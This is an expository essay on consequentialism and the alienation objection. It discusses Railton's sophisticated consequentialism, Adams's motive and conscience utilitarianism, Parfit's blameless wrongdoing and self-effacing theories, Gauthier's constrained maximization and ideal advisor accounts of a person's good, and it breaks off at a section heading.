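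A mechanism of this kind would intrude less than a desire, which helps with goods that even slight monitoring can spoil. But it also seems less like a commitment. Railton's characters know what they are aiming at and sometimes talk about it, so the condition probably has to describe something they can consciously endorse, at least when asked.

Railton concedes that the happiest people may be those who would reject even sophisticated hedonism, because if they could choose between two whole lives, they might knowingly take the less happy one for the sake of something else. A sophisticated hedonist would then have reason to stop believing in hedonism. Railton says this wouldn't refute objective hedonism as a standard for acts, because the hedonist would be changing his beliefs in order to meet that standard.

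### Strength and structure

The obvious objection is that nobody can really value a friend for the friend's own sake if he would end the friendship once it stopped making him happy. Railton replies that "strength is not the same as structure". A commitment's strength is how much it can outweigh, and its structure is how it gives a person reasons. If someone values his wife for her own sake, her need for him is a reason for him to act, and it doesn't have to get its force from some further concern.

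Suppose a man is committed to both his wife and his child, and one day he can't do what both of them need. He can act on at most one commitment, but most people would say he values both people for their own sake. Valuing someone in that way therefore can't require putting her above everything else, and a commitment isn't shown to be merely instrumental by being overridden. Conversely, John's commitment to Anne might be so strong that nothing could make him leave her, and it would still have the wrong structure.

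This answers the motive objection well. The sophisticated hedonist may act because his friend is unhappy, and this reason can be enough to move him without the thought that he will enjoy being kind.

Railton points out that ordinary commitments are conditional in many ways. Affection changes when a friend becomes too predictable or moves to another part of the world. Couples who come to believe that they would be better off apart often do part, and this doesn't prove that they never loved each other. But a relationship that the least change would end would be more like infatuation than love. A sensible hedonist won't keep reconsidering whether to stay, because the commitments that shape a life are hard to override. Railton allows that some commitments, such as a parent's to a child, depend on very little, but he holds that more conditional ones can also be genuine.

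These examples show that love can end for many reasons and still have been love, but not that all those reasons are equally harmless. A man whose affection fades after his friend moves away never made it conditional on the friend staying, whereas a hedonist does make his affection conditional on his own happiness. His friend might mind that condition even if the friendship always meets it. In a note, Railton accepts that what a commitment depends on probably matters, but he leaves open whether commitments that depend on one's own happiness belong to the happiest kinds of life. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, later criticized the reply on this point, arguing that the conditions governing a friendship can spoil it even when the motives within it are good.

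### Juan and Linda

Before applying this to morality, Railton argues that people should not want to be rid of alienation altogether. Strong affection can make a husband grossly overprotective, lead a friend to indulge someone's destructive habits, or lead a parent to favour one child far too much. In these cases, some distance from the feeling helps a person see what the other needs, and Railton thinks this distance can be part of genuine love. He calls the opposite view, that no such distance is desirable as long as affection is strong, "a piece of romanticism".

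Railton also argues that people need distance from their projects to be autonomous. Williams had stressed the harm people suffer when morality makes them treat their deepest projects as things they might have to give up. Railton answers that people often acquire these projects when they are young, from a particular family or class, and that someone who never examines them isn't fully in charge of her own life. She doesn't have to question everything at once or stay detached from what she is doing.

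Railton's examples count against anyone who thinks strong feeling never needs correcting. They are weaker against a more careful romantic, who agrees that the overprotective husband needs correcting but thinks noticing his wife's irritation, or respecting her, might be enough to correct him. Railton's case would be stronger if he showed that moral reflection corrects feelings better than other feelings do.

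He then introduces Juan, who, like John, has always seemed a model husband. When a friend comments on his concern for his wife, Juan says he loves Linda and even likes her, and that after all they've been through, doing things for her is almost part of him. The friend knows Juan has principles, and asks about all the needier people he could help. Juan says the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, and nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who had the greatest need. He thinks people who try to save the world by themselves burn out, but he also says you can't always put your family first.

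John and Juan might do the same things on most days, and both can defend their marriages on moral grounds. Juan gives the moral defence only when his friend asks for one, and he doesn't offer it as his reason for looking after Linda. He would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible, so he meets a counterfactual condition like the hedonist's, but one about morality rather than happiness.

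Williams doubted that a person could see someone as having a special claim on him and also see his love for that person from the standpoint of the general good. Railton thinks people move between more personal and less personal standpoints all the time, and that both help give their lives meaning. Juan moves between them within a single conversation. This doesn't show that he could occupy both at once, but he doesn't seem to need to.

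Railton admits that Juan's love involves "a degree of alienation from Linda". Juan isn't so absorbed in her that he forgets his responsibilities to everyone else, and he is willing to ask whether his marriage is defensible. Railton doesn't think that this deprives the marriage of its value, or that Linda would be hurt to overhear what Juan said, as Anne might be hurt by John's remarks. He adds that anyone who thinks Juan's commitment is lacking because of its conditions has to show that those particular conditions would destroy the relationship. After all, people often love someone partly for his moral character, and Juan asks the question because of his character.

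The critic doesn't need to show that much. She complained that conditional love is less than full love, and a marriage can be less than it might have been without being destroyed. Railton's better argument is that Juan accepts a little alienation from Linda but avoids a good deal of alienation from everyone else. Someone who refuses to consider how his life looks from outside his own small circle is cut off from the people beyond it, and may miss the sense of belonging to something larger.

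Mason (1998), in *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?*, reads the counterfactual condition more generously, as applying to a person's general disposition to have friends rather than to each friendship. On that reading, Juan would not check whether his marriage to Linda in particular was still worth it.

Juan's answer also depends on what Railton counts as good. Railton proposes several goods, including happiness, knowledge, purposeful activity, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty, each valuable in itself. He thinks an act is right if it contributes most to their weighted total in the long run. Stocker's worry about replaceable lovers comes up again here. In a note, Railton says that friends aren't tools for obtaining something further called friendship, because a particular friendship is itself the valued thing. This explains how Linda can matter as more than a means.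 But under the theory, an equally good marriage to somebody else would still be just as valuable, and Linda is irreplaceable to Juan because he loves her.

Railton suggests deciding what belongs on the list by comparing two lives that differ in only one respect and asking which one rational, well-informed and widely experienced people would prefer. So he gives reflection authority over both what is good and how to pursue it. He later developed the idea into an account of a person's good based on what an idealised version of that person would advise.

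### When deliberation defeats itself

Railton distinguishes two kinds of consequentialism that parallel his two kinds of hedonism. Subjective consequentialism is the view that whenever people choose between acts, they should try to work out which would do the most good and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the agent chooses it. A sophisticated consequentialist has a standing commitment to leading the life with the best outcomes but doesn't insist on any one way of making decisions. Railton thinks Juan could be one, if the details were filled in.

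This is close to the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure, which Sidgwick and Hare had both used. Railton adds cases in which deliberating is a bad way to reach the best outcome. In some emergencies, anyone who stops to compare outcomes will act too late, so a consequentialist has reason to train himself to help at once. Other decisions, such as which shoelace to tie first, are too trivial to deliberate about.

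Deliberating about everything would also be impossible. Before I deliberate, it seems that I should decide how long to spend on it. But that is a decision too, so I should first decide how long to spend on that, and so on, and I would never reach the original question. Railton answers that it is often best not to ask how long to deliberate. People have standing dispositions to spend longer on decisions that look important, or where they have useful information, and they can improve these dispositions without consulting them step by step. Chappell argues similarly that a competent person needs reliable habits that prompt her to stop and think when she should, because she can't always deliberate about whether to start deliberating.

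In other cases, thinking itself causes the problem. A timid employee knows that if he deliberates about asking for a raise, he will give in to his timidity and ask for less than he deserves. A self-conscious man who keeps wondering how to behave at a party will behave awkwardly. A tightrope walker must not reflect on the value of keeping his concentration.

These people have different problems. The employee's thinking leads him to the wrong conclusion, so he could decide the evening before and then stick to it. The tightrope walker may reach the correct conclusion about concentration and still fall. Railton adds John, whose readiness to look at everything as a consequentialist keeps him from having something he would himself recognise as important. John's case isn't much like either of the others, because his problem lies in how he regards Anne. Postponing his thoughts about her until the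 evening wouldn't help much.

Sophisticated consequentialists therefore need to acquire new concerns, as the tennis player does, as well as change when they deliberate. Minoo Hojjat (2019), in *Morality and Alienation*, doubts that anyone can do this on purpose, because she thinks that intending to stop seeking happiness in order to become happy requires a contradictory will. This would be a serious problem if people had to change their motives by a single act of will. Railton agrees that motives are harder to control in the short run than behaviour, and remarks that it is easier to say sorry than to say it and mean it. But his tennis player changes his motives gradually, over a long period of practice.

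### The demon and the demand for publicity

Railton thinks Williams exaggerated how much consequentialist thinking people would have to give up, but he asks what would follow if they had to give up all of it. He imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity horribly to the extent that people don't follow a Kantian morality, in which they judge acts by principles of duty and not by results. Sophisticated consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians. They might even have reason to erase consequentialism from human memory so that nobody could revive it.

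Railton denies that this would make objective consequentialism false, or even self-defeating. He says that the conditions under which a theory is true differ from those under which people should accept it, and that philosophers generally recognise this about theories on other subjects. In the demon's world, consequentialism would still explain why people should be Kantians.

A publicity requirement like the one Hooker defends would rule out a theory that might have to be hidden. In Railton's version, people must always be able to recognise the true theory and teach it openly without violating it. He thinks this begs the question against consequentialism, since it would exempt acts of adopting or spreading a moral theory from being judged by their results. Insisting on teaching a decision procedure whatever harm it does also seems to him detached from human concerns. He answers the worry that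 a theory without this requirement could license manipulation by arguing that no decision procedure is safe in every possible circumstance. For example, a different demon could increase manipulation in the world whenever people obeyed Kant's categorical imperative.

The second demon shows that publicity can't guarantee good behaviour, but people who want moral rules to be public worry mostly about ordinary societies, where secrecy tends to help manipulators. Railton concedes that the question is difficult and needs more discussion than he gives it.

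The first demon also creates a difficulty for the indirect reply. In that world, the consequentialist standard would still be true, but nobody would believe it, and there would be no sophisticated consequentialists. Nobody could meet Juan's counterfactual condition, because nobody would remember the standard it refers to. So Railton can defend the theory in such extreme cases, but he can't also keep his picture of a person who loves wholeheartedly and would know if her love stopped being justified.

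Chappell imagines a demon who will torture innocent people unless Sophu, a sophisticated utilitarian, comes to want them to suffer for its own sake. Sophu acquires the desire and saves them. Chappell agrees that the outcome is good, but points out that by utilitarian standards the suffering of innocents is among the things least worth wanting. He concludes that Railton's account shows which desires are useful to have, but doesn't describe the desires that suit someone who accepts the theory. The difference is easy to miss with parental love or friendship, where the useful desire is also an attractive one.

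### Four wrong acts a year

The last part of Railton's case concerns people who know which act is best and don't do it. He imagines that Juan and Linda have a commuting marriage and normally see each other every other week. One week Linda sounds depressed and harried, so Juan decides to make an extra trip. If he stayed at home, he could send the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. In the example, the well would do more good, even after counting Linda's low spirits, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage. Juan knows this and could write the cheque if he tried, but given his character he won't try, and he goes to see Linda.

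Railton says that Juan does the wrong thing but may still have the character he ought to have. To send the money, Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might then become cynical and self-centred and do less good over his life.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Juan faces this choice four times a year, and that each time the gift would do 10 units more good than the trip. He takes all four trips, forgoing 40 units, and produces 960 over the year. If he had sent the money each time and done everything else as before, he would have produced 1,000. But no character he could actually have would lead him to do that. The character that would make him send the money would also make him do 100 units less good in the rest of his life, so he would produce only 900 despite doing the right thing on all four occasions.

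So the best character available to Juan leads him to knowingly act wrongly four times a year. Sidgwick wrote that a utilitarian must think it always wrong to knowingly do anything other than what one believes will best promote universal happiness. Railton can agree that each trip is wrong and still say that an ideal character may include a willingness to make it.

Hare had reached a similar conclusion about the man who can't bring himself to let down his closest friend. Juan is harder to excuse than that man, because he could stay at home if he tried. Railton's case is also more precise, since he specifies that staying at home once would not change Juan's character. If a single gift would turn Juan into the less devoted man, he would gain 10 units and lose far more later, and Railton grants that the gift might then not be the right act.

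Many readers will feel that Juan does nothing wrong by going to see his unhappy wife. Railton points out that when an act-consequentialist calls an act wrong, this only means that some other available act would have been better, not that the act has no merit or that anyone should blame Juan for it. He suspects that readers are partly reacting to the kind of husband who would stay at home and write the cheque. He rejects Robert Adams's proposal that an act is a duty only if the most useful sort of conscience would demand it. Philosophers still disagree about whether Juan's trip is wrong, blameless or simply right.

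The numbers also illustrate the counterfactual condition. Suppose the drought gets worse, so that each gift would do 15 units more good than before. The devoted Juan still produces 960, because he doesn't send the money. The less devoted Juan sends all four gifts, so his total rises from 900 to 960. If the drought gets any worse, the less devoted life does more good, and Juan's commitment requires him to try to become less devoted to Linda. He would not have to recalculate every week, and he might not manage to change. But people who press the condition objection are bothered that how much he should love his wife would depend partly on the water supply in a village neither of them has visited.

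Hojjat argues that the subjective, objective and sophisticated views don't differ in practice for someone who tries to live by them, because each requires the agent to work out what would be best and then act on it. This is roughly true when Juan is deciding what sort of person to become, but not when he is deciding whether to buy the ticket, because a subjective consequentialist who knew that the gift was better would try to send it. Hojjat is more convincing when she says that Railton doesn't establish that closeness leads to more good. His argument requires the less devoted Juan to do worse overall, but he says only that this may be so, and his paper gives no evidence of how often it is.

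Railton had shifted his view by 1988, when *How thinking about character and utilitarianism might lead to rethinking the character of utilitarianism* described a "valoric" utilitarianism that evaluates acts, motives and characters alike by the value they bring about. According to *Valoric Consequentialism* (2008), a blog post about the theory, valoric utilitarianism gives the distinction between right and wrong no fundamental importance. A valoric utilitarian could say that Juan's character is better than the alternative and that his trip is worse than the gift, without having to decide whether a good man did something wrong.

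In the 1984 paper, Railton keeps the harsher verdict but argues that the amount of conflict between love and morality isn't fixed. Williams had objected that consequentialism makes people responsible for all the good they fail to do, so they must be ready to abandon whatever matters most to them. Railton accepts that the theory is demanding, but he thinks how much it disrupts a particular life depends on how bad the world is, what institutions exist and what other people are doing. After an earthquake, everyone may have to make a special effort if there is no organised disaster relief, but volunteers who drop everything to help would probably get in the way of a good public system. He concludes that consequentialists should usually put more effort into changing institutions than into individual efforts to save the world. If a public water programme had already dug the well, Juan could have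 visited Linda that week without doing anything wrong.

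## 1976 to 2000: whether approving a disposition approves the acts it produces

Railton called Juan's trip to see Linda wrong, even though he approved of the character that led Juan to make it. The indirect reply doesn't settle whether Railton was right to do so. Its conclusion is that, by a reflective standard, people who have loving dispositions and act from them deserve approval, which can mean two things. A reflective person might approve of a loving life the way someone can think a newspaper is the best one available without approving of every article. Or she might approve of everything that people do out of love. A mother does thousands of things out of love for her child, and she can't have a love that produces only the good ones. Does approving of her love mean approving of each of those acts?

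In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a loving act can be wrong even if it comes from one of the best dispositions a person could have. Other philosophers have thought that if it is right or rational to have a disposition, it is also right or rational to act on it. Global consequentialists judge acts, motives and everything else directly by their results, and accept that these judgments may conflict.

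### Jack at Chartres

One of the main examples in this debate is Jack, an art lover in *Motive Utilitarianism* (Adams 1976) who is visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. He had planned to stay for the morning, but he is so excited that he stays all day and tries to see everything. He will miss dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and have trouble finding a bed. The day as a whole will have been worth it, but not every part of it. He is now looking at the carvings on the stone choir screen, which he enjoys less than the rest and won't remember well. He would be happier on balance if he skipped them and left earlier. He knows this, but he brushes the thought aside and goes on looking.

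By act-utilitarian standards, Jack is wrong to stay at the choir screen. But he would have left only if he had cared more about maximising utility than about seeing the whole cathedral, and then he would probably have enjoyed all of it much less. Adams uses "motive utilitarianism" for the view that one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it has more utility. By that standard Jack's enthusiasm is right, although it leads him to do several wrong things.

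If Jack kept his enthusiasm and added an even stronger concern for utility, he would leave the building on time, but Adams argues that people who are so anxious not to waste any happiness tend to enjoy life less. Replacing this general concern with particular desires, each exactly as strong as its object is useful, wouldn't help, because a strong desire to leave early would distract Jack just as much. This is a claim about psychology, and it isn't true of everyone, since some people can enjoy a cathedral while keeping an eye on the clock, but Adams's argument requires only that some people be like Jack.

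The benefits of Jack's enthusiasm don't justify the time he spends at the choir screen, because that time doesn't produce them. If he tore himself away, he would still have enjoyed the rest of his visit. Adams, crediting Gregory Kavka, notes that intentions can work the same way. The intention to retaliate if attacked may be useful even if retaliating would not be.

Suppose Jack used to be an overconscientious utilitarian and took a course of "capriciousness training" to loosen up. Someone might then say that his lingering is an unavoidable part of a larger right action that began when he enrolled. Nobody says that a man was right to jump from a burning building but wrong to hit the ground. Adams answers that the man who jumps has no further choice to make, but Jack can still leave the choir screen, and when he took the course he may never have imagined being in Chartres. Jack also seems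 no guiltier if he has always been easygoing and never took a course.

Adams makes a related point by comparing Martha and Mary. Martha is ruled by the desire to maximise utility. She knows she and the people around her would be happier if she had other strong interests, and she has done everything she can to acquire some but has failed. Mary has always had them. Martha has acted as well as she could, but a motive utilitarian has reason to say she has lived less well than Mary. Approving of a disposition is therefore different from approving of someone's efforts to acquire it. Whether someone has a disposition that reflection would approve of may also be a matter of luck.

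### Blameless wrongdoing

Parfit applies similar reasoning to love. Clare, a consequentialist, can give her child some benefit or give an unfortunate stranger much greater benefits, and she benefits her child because she loves him. Even after allowing that a parent's care may be good in itself, she believes she has made the outcome worse and so acted wrongly. But most of the best sets of motives a person could have include strong love for her children, and it would be wrong for Clare to make herself lose that love. Parfit calls her act blameless wrongdoing, because the act is immoral but Clare isn't.

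He describes a parallel case about self-interest. Kate is a writer who wants above all to write good books. Because of this desire, she finds her work rewarding, but she also works so hard that she sometimes collapses and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would do so only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her. If it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself, Kate sometimes acts irrationally because of a desire that it would be irrational to lose.

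Clare could have helped the stranger if she had wanted to, so her choice doesn't look like an unavoidable side effect of loving her child, as pain can be of surgery. Parfit has her answer that she would have acted differently only if she had had different motives, which would have made things worse overall. This answer assumes that people's desires and dispositions always determine what they do. If that is false, Clare can say only that it would have been very hard to act differently, and Parfit concedes that she would then be bad, though "only in a very weak sense".

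In a harsher version of the case, Clare saves her child's life and lets several strangers die, so it might have been better, on the whole, if she had never loved him. Parfit has her reply that she had no reason to expect such a situation, and that nobody can stop loving a child quickly enough to save people who are about to die. The world might be better if parents' love switched off whenever more lives were at stake, but human beings can't love in that way. Clare's excuse now depends on what she could have known and changed, rather than on her love having good results.

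Parfit thinks that Clare shouldn't feel remorse or try to act differently next time. This may make it hard to believe that she really thinks she did wrong. He answers that she thinks the strangers' deaths were much worse than her child's would have been, and on her theory that is enough to make the act wrong. According to *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, consequentialists of the period generally agreed that an agent's motives don't affect whether her act is right.

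### When people should stop believing the theory

If people get used to Clare's idea that they can do wrong without being bad, they may stop caring much about doing wrong. Parfit doubts this, but he considers what would follow. The outcome might be better if people always felt remorse when they thought they had done wrong, and had different beliefs about which acts are wrong. Consequentialism would then be self-effacing, because by its own standard people should believe something else.

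Parfit distinguishes this from a theory being indirectly self-defeating, which means that people achieve the aims the theory gives them less well if they try to achieve them. The paradox of hedonism is an example. The hedonist in that case may need only to have other desires, but if his theory is self-effacing, he must also stop believing it. Like Railton, Parfit doesn't think either problem shows that a theory is false.

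But people can't usually stop believing something just because they would be better off without it, so Parfit imagines hypnotists who change everyone's moral beliefs and then make them forget that this happened. People who no longer remember why they adopted their new morality, however, won't know when to revise it, and might keep it even if it later made nuclear war more likely. He concludes that consequentialism is at most partly self-effacing. Even if most people should stop believing it, a few should go on believing it and keep evidence of what happened, which they would reveal only if the new morality became disastrous.

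Williams had said that a utilitarianism which asks only that people think in whatever way is for the best no longer deserves the name. Parfit finds this puzzling, since that is a specific demand. He also points out that if all consequentialists managed to change their beliefs, their earlier consequentialism would still affect how people lived. He leaves open whether a self-effacing moral theory could be true. It could if moral theories can be true in a straightforward way, but if morality is a social product, an acceptable theory may have to be one that people can openly share.

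### Whether acts inherit approval

Adams had also worried about moral seriousness, but he responded by changing the account of duty. If it is better for Jack not even to try to do what he ought to do, Adams doubts that this "ought" expresses a moral obligation. He therefore suggests that people have a duty to do something if and only if the most useful kind of conscience they could have would demand it. He calls this conscience utilitarianism. A useful conscience would include a strong desire to live well and avoid doing serious harm, but someone who had it wouldn't worry about small losses of utility. So Jack does nothing wrong at the choir screen. Shoplifting and trivial lies would still be wrong even when they did very little harm, because the most useful conscience would object to them.

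On this view, Jack's act is permissible because a good conscience would overlook it, not because it came from a good motive. If he had lingered out of laziness, he would still have done nothing wrong, though Adams might criticise the laziness.

The proposal works best when little is at stake. Clare denies the stranger much greater benefits than she gives her child, and a useful conscience might well make her feel guilty about that. Adams wonders whether the best kind of person would sometimes be unable to sacrifice a friend's happiness even for an important duty. If so, she should feel guilty about failing in her duty, but she could have done it only with motives she ought to be ashamed of. Adams says he doesn't know whether such cases exist.

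David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, argued that acts inherit rationality more fully from the dispositions that produce them. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he started from the economists' view that a rational person maximises her own utility, and from the fact that everyone can do worse when each person tries to do this directly. Parfit gives an example. Your car breaks down at midnight in the desert, and the only other driver would take you home for a reward, but you can't pay him until you get there. You can't lie convincingly, and you never do anything you think will be worse for you. You both know that you would keep the money once you were home, so he leaves you there. You would have done better if you had been trustworthy.

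*Two Gauthiers?*, by MacIntosh, outlines Gauthier's argument that it is rational to become disposed to act morally towards people who have the same disposition, because those who have it do better in dealing with one another. Gauthier calls someone with this disposition a constrained maximizer, and he thinks it is also rational for her to act on it once she has it. So a traveller who had become trustworthy would act rationally in paying the driver when she got home, even though she would be richer if she didn't. If rightness worked in the same way, Clare's act would be right because her love is right.

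Parfit tests the idea with a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after Thomas Schelling, who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict*. A man breaks into your house and threatens to shoot your children one by one unless you open the safe. If you open it, he will probably kill all of you anyway, so that nobody can describe his car. You have a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. You drink some, reel around the room and tell him that you love your children, so he should please kill them. He can't get anything out of you in this state, so he can only run away. It would be irrational to take an antidote while he was still in the house. But although it was rational to take the drug, it is still irrational to ask someone to kill your children because you love them.

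In another of Parfit's cases the agent can reason normally, so a defender of inheritance can't dismiss it as he might dismiss this one, by saying that a raving man isn't really deciding anything. You are enslaved on a desert island by someone who has a bomb and always carries out his threats. You turn yourself into someone who always ignores threats. He can see that you have changed, and your slavery ends. One day he forgets that you have changed and threatens to blow up the island unless you give him a coconut. You refuse, and you both die. It was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but Parfit thinks it is plainly irrational to ignore this one. Gauthier wasn't persuaded, and seventeen years later Parfit (2001) was still trying to refute him in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*.

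The defender could retreat further and say that acting on a useful disposition is rational only if you still end up better off than you would have been without it. The traveller who pays the driver is better off than if she had spent the night in the desert. The man who dies over the coconut is worse off than if he had remained a slave, since in Parfit's story his life as a slave was worth living. This restriction might save Gauthier's view of promises, but it wouldn't support the same claim about right and wrong. Parfit imagines a criminal who will kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed doing something obscene. The man rightly agrees, although he knows that the criminal will use the film to blackmail him into helping with minor crimes. He is far better off than if he had refused, because his children are alive, but he still acts wrongly each time he helps with a crime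 just to save his career. Parfit expects most people who reject consequentialism to agree.

Conscience utilitarianism seems to give the right answer here, because a useful conscience would object to helping the criminal. The theory would have more difficulty if the criminal threatened to kill the children unless the man lost all his scruples about minor crimes. The most useful conscience the man could have would then allow those crimes. Adams could reply that he means the kind of conscience that is most useful for people in general.

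In all these cases, the disposition is valuable because of how other people, such as the robber who runs away, respond to it. A mother's love, however, does much of its good through the acts it produces, such as getting up at night or reading to a child with a fever. So a reflective person who approves of her love will also approve of most of what she does out of love. But the reason for approving of those acts is that they are good for the child, which is no reason to approve of the exceptions.

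### Judging everything by its results

Parfit points out that consequentialism applies to anything that can make outcomes better or worse, including emotions, beliefs, "the colour of our eyes, the climate". Baker and Maguire call this global consequentialism and list Shelly Kagan, Fred Feldman, and Philip Pettit and Michael Smith among its other defenders. On this view, Clare ought to have the motives that would have the best results and do the act that would have the best results, even if nobody with those motives would do that act. By the same standard, she ought to feel remorse if and only if that would do some good.

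This isn't a contradiction. The best coat, the best boots and the best hat may not go together, but each can still be the best. Baker and Maguire object that a good friend's or parent's actions, motives, feelings and ways of thinking do fit together, both at any one time and over the years, which they call "multi-focal fittingness". The ideal of parental love supports Clare in wanting to help her child, in helping him, and in doing so because she cares about him more. A global consequentialist tells her to keep the motive but help the stranger.

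Baker and Maguire think this can also undermine people's commitments. Suppose a woman ought to be committed to her work, but acting from some other motive would always have better results. Her commitment might survive a few exceptions, but they doubt it could survive the clear judgement that it should never motivate her.

They also doubt that the most useful motives would be loving ones. It might often do more good to abandon one's friends and family, make millions at a hedge fund and give the money to the poor. Parfit sees a similar problem. He thinks the world would be worse if everyone were always disposed to do whatever had the best results, because most happiness comes from love and other strong desires. But most people won't become like that, so one more person without close ties might do a great deal of good. A consequentialist could therefore approve of love in general and still conclude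 that she should avoid it herself. Parfit finds a collective version of the theory very appealing, on which each person should have the motives that would be best if everyone had them. But he warns that under some versions people should ignore what others will really do, which could be disastrous.

Consequentialists can get more unity by applying their standard to something larger, such as a whole commitment or character. Baker and Maguire call such theories levelled consequentialism. On the indirect version, people ought to do whatever follows from the commitments they ought to have. If Clare ought to be a devoted mother, then she ought to want to help her child, to help him and to be glad that she did. As in Hare's model, she would use the theory to think about her commitments but not to decide what to do for her son. Baker and Maguire are optimistic that people can keep these two kinds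 of thinking separate. They cite John Rawls, who argued in 1955 that someone can defend the practice of punishment by its benefits but decide whether to punish a particular person without considering those benefits.

This is probably the best consequentialist answer, but it raises the question of inheritance again. The blackmailed man ought to have a disposition that leads him to do wrong, so defenders of this answer need to explain why loving commitments justify the acts that follow from them when his disposition doesn't. Baker and Maguire add that the answer leaves consequentialism with less authority over what people do. That matters more to someone who wants consequentialism to explain all of ethics than to someone who only wants to show that reflection can approve of love.

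A global consequentialist could also say that Clare isn't divided. She helped her child because she loves him, and she is glad she did. She also believes another act would have been better, but this belief doesn't have to motivate her. Baker and Maguire are right that she can't do everything she ought to do according to the theory, but Parfit accepts this. Parental love also doesn't require her to think she should always favour her child. The mother who left her feverish daughter to drive the neighbour's son to hospital was no less loving. The reply is less convincing when the stranger is only slightly worse off. Most parents who chose their own child in that case would think they had done the right thing, and a global consequentialist asks them to believe they hadn't.

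### Looking back on a loving act

Suppose Clare spends her savings on a music course for her son, when the same money would have paid for an operation a stranger badly needed. That evening, she thinks calmly about what she has done.

On Parfit's account, Clare should conclude that she did the wrong thing. She can regret that the stranger didn't have the operation, but she needn't feel remorse, and it would be wrong to try to love her son less. Parfit says that people like Kate can regard the irrationality of what they do "with complacency". This would be too relaxed if Clare could do better without changing how she feels about her son. For example, she might be able to set up a monthly donation, so that some of the money was gone before she next thought about music courses. If that would do more good and leave her love intact, by her own standard she ought to do it.

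If she is a global consequentialist, she also has to ask whether guilt would be useful. It might make her more generous next time, or just make her resent her son. She could find it hard to start or stop feeling guilty just because it would be useful.

Adams would have her ask whether the most useful conscience would have objected. It probably wouldn't if the stranger had only missed a small treat. But it might object to letting him go without an operation, and if it did, she should feel guilty.

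If acts inherit their rightness from dispositions, Clare only has to ask whether it is good that she loves her son as she does. If it is, she did nothing wrong, regardless of what happened to the stranger. This conclusion would be the most comforting, but it would make it harder for her to notice when her love was going wrong. People usually discover that they have become overprotective or unfair by recognising that particular things they did out of love were mistakes.

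## 1986 to 1995: what an idealized self would want the actual self to want

When Clare thinks over what she did with her savings, she is probably tired, knows only some of the facts and wants to think well of herself. The indirect reply relies on a better judge, someone informed, calm and careful who would prefer a life with love in it to one of constant checking. Defenders of one family of theories describe this judge more exactly, because they think something is good for you, roughly, if a fully informed and rational version of you would want it for you.

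Sidgwick considered a version of this view in 1874, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and John Harsanyi later proposed their own. Connie Rosati (1995) calls views of this kind "Ideal Advisor" theories. Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind them. One is that a person's good must have something to do with what moves her. The other is that her motives improve when she knows the facts, so a want based on a mistake doesn't count.

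These theories concern a person's own good, not what is morally right. They also change the authority objection a little, because the judge is now a version of the person herself. An idealized Clare starts with Clare's attachments, whereas Hare's archangel gave everyone's desires equal weight.

### Why the simple version fails

The simplest theory is that something is good for a person if she would want it for herself were she fully informed. This works for a man who reaches for a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. But suppose a woman wants to see a film tonight and doesn't know when it starts. It would be good for her to look up the times. Her fully informed self already knows them and doesn't want to look them up, so by this test looking them up isn't good for her.

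Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named this kind of mistake and found an instance in Rawls's definition of "good". Philosophers commit the conditional fallacy when they explain one thing by what would happen under certain conditions and overlook that those conditions would change the thing they are explaining. The woman has a use for the film times only because she is ignorant, but the theory relies on what she would want once her ignorance was removed.

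The same mistake can be made about enjoyment. Much of what people enjoy unreflectively depends on their not knowing what comes next. Someone who knew everything about her circumstances couldn't wonder who was at the door, and she would get little from a detective novel. It doesn't follow that her actual self, who lacks that knowledge, should give up detective novels.

### Lonnie and the milk

Railton offered a repair in his 1986 essay "Moral Realism" (reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, 2003). He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and a flawless ability to choose means to his ends. Railton calls this idealized person A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. For example, A+ knows when a film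 starts, but he can see that he would need to look it up if he were in A's place.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. His idealized self, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. He also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear liquids and how quickly they would help. So Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, although he isn't thirsty himself.

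A+ can therefore recommend wants that he doesn't have himself, which helps the indirect reply. An adviser who thinks about everything can want the actual person simply to want to see her sister. But wanting something may be useful even when getting it isn't. If a demon rewarded Lonnie for wanting a saucer of mud, Lonnie-Plus would want him to want one, and on Railton's definition the mud would then be good for him. The sensible response is to ask the adviser separately about the want and about its object, much as global consequentialists judge motives and acts separately.

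Railton thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of his dehydration, his tastes and the properties of the drinks, not because Lonnie-Plus thinks so. Those same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would form that opinion. A romantic who thinks a mother's delight in her child is good before anyone examines it can accept this much. She can still object that the relevant facts are those to which A+ would respond. If A+ were insensitive to something valuable in the mother's delight, the theory would leave it out.

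Lonnie also learns what is good for him without much reflection. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he notices a sign for 7-Up, buys some because it reminds him of home, and feels better by the next morning. After several trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. Railton calls this "largely unreflective experimentation". He argues that people must have some ability like this, because creatures whose wants never came to fit their needs wouldn't have survived long.

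If Railton is right, an adviser has some reason to trust Lonnie's impulses, since experience has already corrected many of them. But he admits that this process is unreliable, especially when a want has indirect bad results, and that some people never adjust to their most fundamental interests. An overprotective father, for example, gets a calm child tonight and may not see the harm for fifteen years, whereas an upset stomach corrects a taste for milk within hours.

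### Copying the adviser or taking the advice

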